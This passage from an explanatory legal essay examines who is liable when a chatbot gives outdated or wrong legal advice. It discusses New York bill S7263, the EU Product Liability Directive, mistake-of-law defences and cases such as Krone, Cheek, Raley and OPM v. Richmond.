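A bill in New York, S7263, would make some of these claims easier. Users could sue the "proprietor" of a chatbot for actual harm from advice that only a licensed professional may give, and the proprietor could not avoid liability by telling them that the chatbot is an AI system. Mondaq's *New York Moves To Curb "AI Impersonation" Of Licensed Professionals* explains that proprietors are those who own, operate or deploy the chatbot, but not developers that only license their technology to them. OpenAI would be the proprietor of ChatGPT. If such a law applied to the worker, she could sue the company behind an employment-law app but not the separate company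 that trained its model.

The bill has not become law. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026. Dechert, a law firm, compares it with narrower laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee, which concern mental health care and would not help someone who received wrong legal advice.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defective product caused the damage. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Article 4 counts software as a product, and the directive's introductory recitals mention AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

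Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe and the manufacturer still controlled those updates. At first sight, this exception covers a model that gave the right deadline when it was released and the wrong one after parliament changed it.

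But the worker would still lose, for two reasons. "Defective" means that the product lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a wrong deadline is not normally a question of safety. Article 6 also limits the damage that counts to:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
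- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally.

Under the directive's recitals, purely economic loss does not by itself trigger liability, so the directive covers neither her lost 8,000 euros nor a fine. A company fined after following an outdated answer is also excluded because only natural persons can claim.

Advice based on outdated law could still cause damage on that list. Suppose a chatbot gives a homeowner a repealed rule on electrical wiring, and the wiring starts a fire that destroys her house. She could claim for the house, but the provider would argue that the fault was in the information, not the software, and the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. The European Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). A newspaper column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin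 for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice hurt her foot. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

Unlike a newspaper column, a model's answer is generated afresh for each user, so one could argue that a wrong answer is a software malfunction. The Court of Justice has not yet decided the point. People in the EU have to rely on national contract and negligence law to seek compensation for lost claims and fines. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

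### Pleading a mistake of law

An outdated answer can also lead someone to break the law. Courts generally don't accept ignorance of the law as an excuse, but some exceptions might help a person who followed a chatbot's advice.

Some offences require the defendant to know of the legal duty. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that an honest belief that the tax code imposed no duty, even an unreasonable one, can defeat a charge of wilful tax evasion. A saved conversation with a chatbot could be evidence of such a belief. The defendant would still owe the tax, and most regulatory offences do not require this kind of knowledge.

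Under section 17 of the German Criminal Code, someone who could not have known that their act was wrong is not guilty, while a mistake they could have avoided can only reduce the sentence. German courts expect people in doubt to ask a competent and reliable source, such as a lawyer or the responsible authority. A general chatbot that warns of possible errors would probably not qualify.

In *Schenker* (2013), the European Court of Justice held that a company that breaks EU competition law can't escape a fine on the grounds that its lawyer, or even a national authority, had told it that its conduct was legal. Under the AI Act, authorities setting a fine consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company that relied on an outdated list of banned practices could therefore ask for a lower fine, though its failure to check the list might count as negligence.

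Official advice carries more weight in criminal cases. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), members of a state commission told witnesses they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. State law gave them no such right, and Ohio prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned convictions because the state had misled the witnesses. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, allows a similar defence for people who reasonably rely on an official interpretation by the body responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law.

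It is uncertain whether an answer from an official chatbot would count as such an interpretation. It is more likely to count if the chatbot is run by the agency that enforces the rule than if it is a general city service such as MyCity. A prominent disclaimer or a link to the correct text would make reliance less reasonable. A shop owner who had saved an unqualified answer from the enforcing agency's chatbot would have a serious argument against punishment, but only for what she did before learning of the mistake.

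That argument doesn't create a right to money that the current law denies. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, received a federal disability pension that stopped if he earned too much. Until 1982 he would have lost it only by exceeding the limit two years in a row, but Congress then reduced that to one year. In 1986 he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn as a school bus driver. The specialist explained the repealed rule and gave him an official document from 1981 that still contained it. Richmond worked overtime, exceeded the limit and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against him because only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. A pensioner who got the same answer from a government chatbot would presumably lose too.
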